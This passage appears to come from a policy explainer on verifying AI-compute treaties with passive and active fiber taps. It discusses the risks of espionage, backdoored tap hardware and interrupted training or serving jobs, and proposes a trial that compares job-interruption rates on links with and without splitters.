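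People other than the inspector could also use a monitor port to spy. An employee or intruder could connect a receiver and copy traffic without touching the live link. This risk isn't entirely new, because many switches can already copy traffic through port mirroring. To reduce it, the parties could seal the monitor fibers and put their ends in an enclosure that neither side can open alone. A port in the switch chip is harder to secure this way because software might be able to turn it on. A vendor could therefore leave out the port's external connection in products sold for other uses.

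The tap hardware itself could contain a backdoor, or the inspector could slip altered devices into a shipment. Cankaya recommends watching the devices throughout transport. Baker and colleagues would have both sides check that the devices work as intended and have no hidden functions. Sabotage is easier to rule out on internal links, where a passive tap can't insert false data into a training run. An active tap at the boundary could alter messages, so Cankaya would put the operator's splitters before and after it.

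The reliability objection is harder to answer by analysis alone. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit serving a chatbot could earn $100,000 a day, and an active tap that failed without a backup would interrupt that income. He expects redundant hardware to solve this at the boundary. Splitters on internal links have no electronics to fail, but they reduce the light that reaches the receiver.

Cankaya suggests judging that effect by how often jobs are interrupted each year, a measure Meta has proposed. A trial could compare interruption rates on otherwise similar links with and without splitters. It could start on a pluggable network, but also testing a co-packaged switch with all 1,152 fibers tapped would make the results more useful to treaty drafters.
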